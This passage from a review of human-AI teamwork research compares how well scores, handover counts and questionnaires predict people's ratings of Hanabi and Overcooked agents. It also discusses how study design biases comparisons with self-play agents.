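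Siu and colleagues then looked for measurements from games between agents that would predict people's ratings. One of the eight agents moved at random. Everyone disliked it and no agent could score with it, so including it makes almost any measure of competence look like a good predictor. The table gives correlations with the teamwork rating, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

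| Measurement | All eight agents | Without the random agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score with people | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play with the same training method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play with other methods | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Variety of actions | −0.09 | 0.30 |
| Link between one player's action and the next player's | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

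Without the random agent, cross-play with other methods had no significant relationship with people's ratings (p = .344). The other-play agent had the highest cross-play score, at 16.4 points, followed by Any-Play, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play, at 16.1. Both agents received low ratings and scored less with people than the off-belief agents, whose cross-play scores were between 12.5 and 14.8. Cross-play scores depend on which agents are in the pool, and this pool included several from methods related to other-play. The researchers acknowledge that a different pool might have produced a stronger correlation.

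Variety of actions is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is how often the agent takes action $x$ out of 20 possible actions. It is zero for an agent that always discards its first card, and high for one that uses many kinds of move about equally often. The link between consecutive actions measures how much knowing one player's action helps to predict the partner's next one. People gave the highest ratings to agents with intermediate values. Any-Play had one of the two highest values, which may mean that it relied on quick responses to signals that people could not interpret.

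None of these relationships is strong. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in ratings. There were only seven agents besides the random one, and they differed in many ways, so recruiting more people would make each agent's average rating more precise but wouldn't show which of the agent's properties caused it.

Siu and colleagues also emphasise that scores between agents sometimes predicted ratings better than scores with people did. Without the random agent, this claim depends on correlations with ratings of 0.23 for scores between agents and 0.20 for scores with people. The difference is weak evidence because the two figures describe different sets of agents. The first leaves out the rule-based agents, since cross-play with the same training method applies only to learned ones.

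People seem to react strongly to visible mistakes. Players could click a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. When they marked a card that an agent had played, 43% of the time the hints had already shown that it would not fit. When they marked a discard, 13% of the time the card was known to be playable. The researchers estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower an agent's teamwork rating by 9 points, on a scale that the paper gives as 0 to 35. But apart from the random agent, no agent did this on more than about half a percent of its turns, so the estimate extends well beyond the data.

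The study could not include agents trained on human games because their developers had not released them, so we still don't know whether people would prefer those agents to off-belief ones. Siu and colleagues add that recordings of human pairs probably don't show how people change their effort or strategy when they lose trust in an agent. A human proxy cloned from such recordings would also miss those changes. It would keep giving hints to an agent that had ignored the last five, whereas some of the people in 2021 gave up.

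### A high score earned by working alone

An agent can also earn a high score without cooperating. Suppose a person in Counter Circuit keeps putting onions on the middle counter for the agent to cook. The agent ignores those onions, fetches nine itself and serves three soups, which earns 60 points. Another team also earns 60 points, but its agent works with its partner, making the three soups from nine onions that the person passed across.

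Biswas and colleagues count how often one player's action makes the other's possible. They describe each action $a$ by its preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which are facts that must be true before a player can take it, and by the facts it makes true, $\text{add}(a)$. Player $i$'s action depends on an earlier action by player $j$ if

$$\text{add}(a_j) \subseteq \text{pre}(a_i).$$

When a player puts an onion on the counter, the condition "onion on counter" becomes true, and the partner can pick the onion up only if that condition is true. The handover counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the players don't just pass it back and forth. In the example, the first team has no constructive handovers and the second has nine.

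The researchers paired the four agents with 36 students, five of them in a pilot. They used Counter Circuit, where either cook can make soup alone, and Forced Coordination, where the cooks have to pass things to each other. The table shows averages for teams of one student and one agent. An "ignored offer" is an item that the student put down where the agent could have used it but did not.

| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive handovers | Ignored offers | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive handovers | Ignored offers |
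|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| Maximum-entropy population | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| Hidden-utility self-play | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

Scores correlated strongly with constructive handovers in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81) but only weakly in Counter Circuit (r = 0.19). The strong correlation is unsurprising, because no team can serve soup in Forced Coordination without handovers. The weak correlation matters more, because researchers often use Counter Circuit to show that their agents cooperate with people.

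The agents also responded poorly to a scripted partner in Counter Circuit that kept putting onions on the counter. Teams with COLE averaged 0.6 constructive handovers, compared with 4.4 when both cooks followed the handover strategy. Fictitious Co-Play and hidden-utility agents used none of the onions.

However, few handovers do not always mean poor teamwork. Two cooks who each look after one pot and stay out of each other's way may be coordinating well but would score zero on this measure. Some of the ignored offers may not have been offers, because people also put an onion down to free their hands.

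Results from Biswas and colleagues suggest that scores can mislead when people are paired with ordinary self-play agents, although they did not test such pairs. A fast self-play agent can earn points alone while its partner stands aside, and the score does not show that the two failed to coordinate. Limiting an agent's speed reduces this problem. The human study in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* limited its agents to acting no more often than people can.

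The researchers also added constructive handovers to the reward when they trained three of the methods. The agents learned to make more handovers and scored about the same. This reward could also teach an agent to pass onions when carrying them would be quicker, and the researchers have not yet tested the new agents with people.

### Questionnaires about the partner

Researchers can also ask people directly what makes a good partner, which may capture things that scores and handovers leave out. Most studies use their own questions, which makes the answers hard to compare. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues developed two standard questionnaires and tested them with 409 people across three studies. One used Hanabi, another a chatbot that helped check facts, and the third a route planner for electric cars.

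The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about the partner, such as "I had the feeling that the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve." The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements about the team, the partner's contribution and the person's own. People rate their agreement from 1 to 6. Versions for human partners allow direct comparisons between AI and human partners.

In the Hanabi study, 94 students played two games with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

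| Average rating, from 1 to 6 | Human partner | Rule-based agent | Reinforcement-learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived cooperativity | 4.1 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| Teaming perception | 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Own contribution (part of teaming perception) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

People rated the rule-based agent almost as highly as a human partner, with a small difference on the first scale (p = .021) and no significant difference on the second. The reinforcement-learning agent scored far below both. People rated their own contribution about the same whichever partner they had, so they evidently did not blame themselves when the team worked badly.

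The reinforcement-learning agent had trained with the rule-based agent, not with a copy of itself, so its low rating isn't direct evidence about self-play. Agents trained this way tend to play well with their training partner and badly with others, which is why Attig and colleagues expected people to rate it lowest. A self-play agent also learns to suit a single partner, so it could have the same problem, but this study didn't test that.

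Participants learned whether their partner was a person or an agent after playing but before filling in the questionnaires. Some of the human partner's small lead could therefore come from people's attitudes to AI. Attig and colleagues also say that future work should compare the ratings with measures such as task performance and error rates. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much the ratings reflect cooperation rather than winning or losing.

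### How study designs affect the comparison with self-play

Many participants in these studies are crowdworkers or students who are new to the game. About 64% of Biswas and colleagues' participants had no experience of Overcooked. Beginners are slow and make mistakes, which especially hurts self-play agents, because they trained with partners as quick as themselves, and favours agents that trained with half-trained partners. Tests with beginners may therefore exaggerate how badly self-play agents would do with experienced players. In Hanabi, such tests can instead make agents look better than they would with experts, because beginners may not notice when an agent breaks the conventions that experts rely on.

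Short sessions probably also make self-play agents look worse. Their habits are fixed, so people can learn them, as they did in Cramped Room when they stopped standing in the agent's way. Kang and colleagues' games lasted 60 seconds, which leaves little time for that. But longer sessions would give people more time to become frustrated, so a self-play agent's scores could improve while people's opinion of it got worse.

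The choice of kitchen can matter as much as the choice of agent. In two kitchens, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did almost as well with each other as with their own copies, but in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit they did far worse with each other. Jha and colleagues tested their methods with people only in those last two kitchens, as did Zhang and colleagues. An advantage over self-play in those two may be much smaller in other kitchens, and an average that includes the easy kitchens can hide a serious failure in a harder one.

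Many studies also lack a comparison with pairs of people, so it is unclear how much of a low score is due to the agent and how much to the game's difficulty. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports an average of 17 points for human pairs on the website hanab.live, compared with 15 for people paired with the best rule-based agents. But many players on that site share conventions, and Bard and colleagues noticed that online players often abandon a game once a perfect score is out of reach. If the average covers only finished games, it may be too high for ordinary pairs, which would make a self-play agent seem further below human level than it is.

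Some studies leave out self-play as well. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* compared three agents that had all trained with simulated partners, so it can show which of them did best but not how much any of them improved on self-play. Simmons and colleagues plan to have each participant also play alone, and to compare the agents relative to that person's own level of play. This would make it harder for a few skilled players to distort the comparison.

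Finally, most researchers test a method they invented against baselines they trained themselves. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a typical case, people gave the new agent an average coordination rating of 5.01, compared with 3.68 and 3.26 for two existing methods. Such a result can be sound, but researchers usually know their own method best and may tune it more carefully. Self-play baselines vary enough for this to matter. In Forced Coordination, Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents did much better with each other than Kang and colleagues' did, so a new method would seem far more impressive next to Kang and colleagues' agents.

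The two Hanabi preference studies are less open to this objection. In 2021, Siu and colleagues compared two agents that other people had built. The 2025 study included Any-Play, which one of the study's researchers, Ross Allen, had helped to design, but Any-Play received low ratings.
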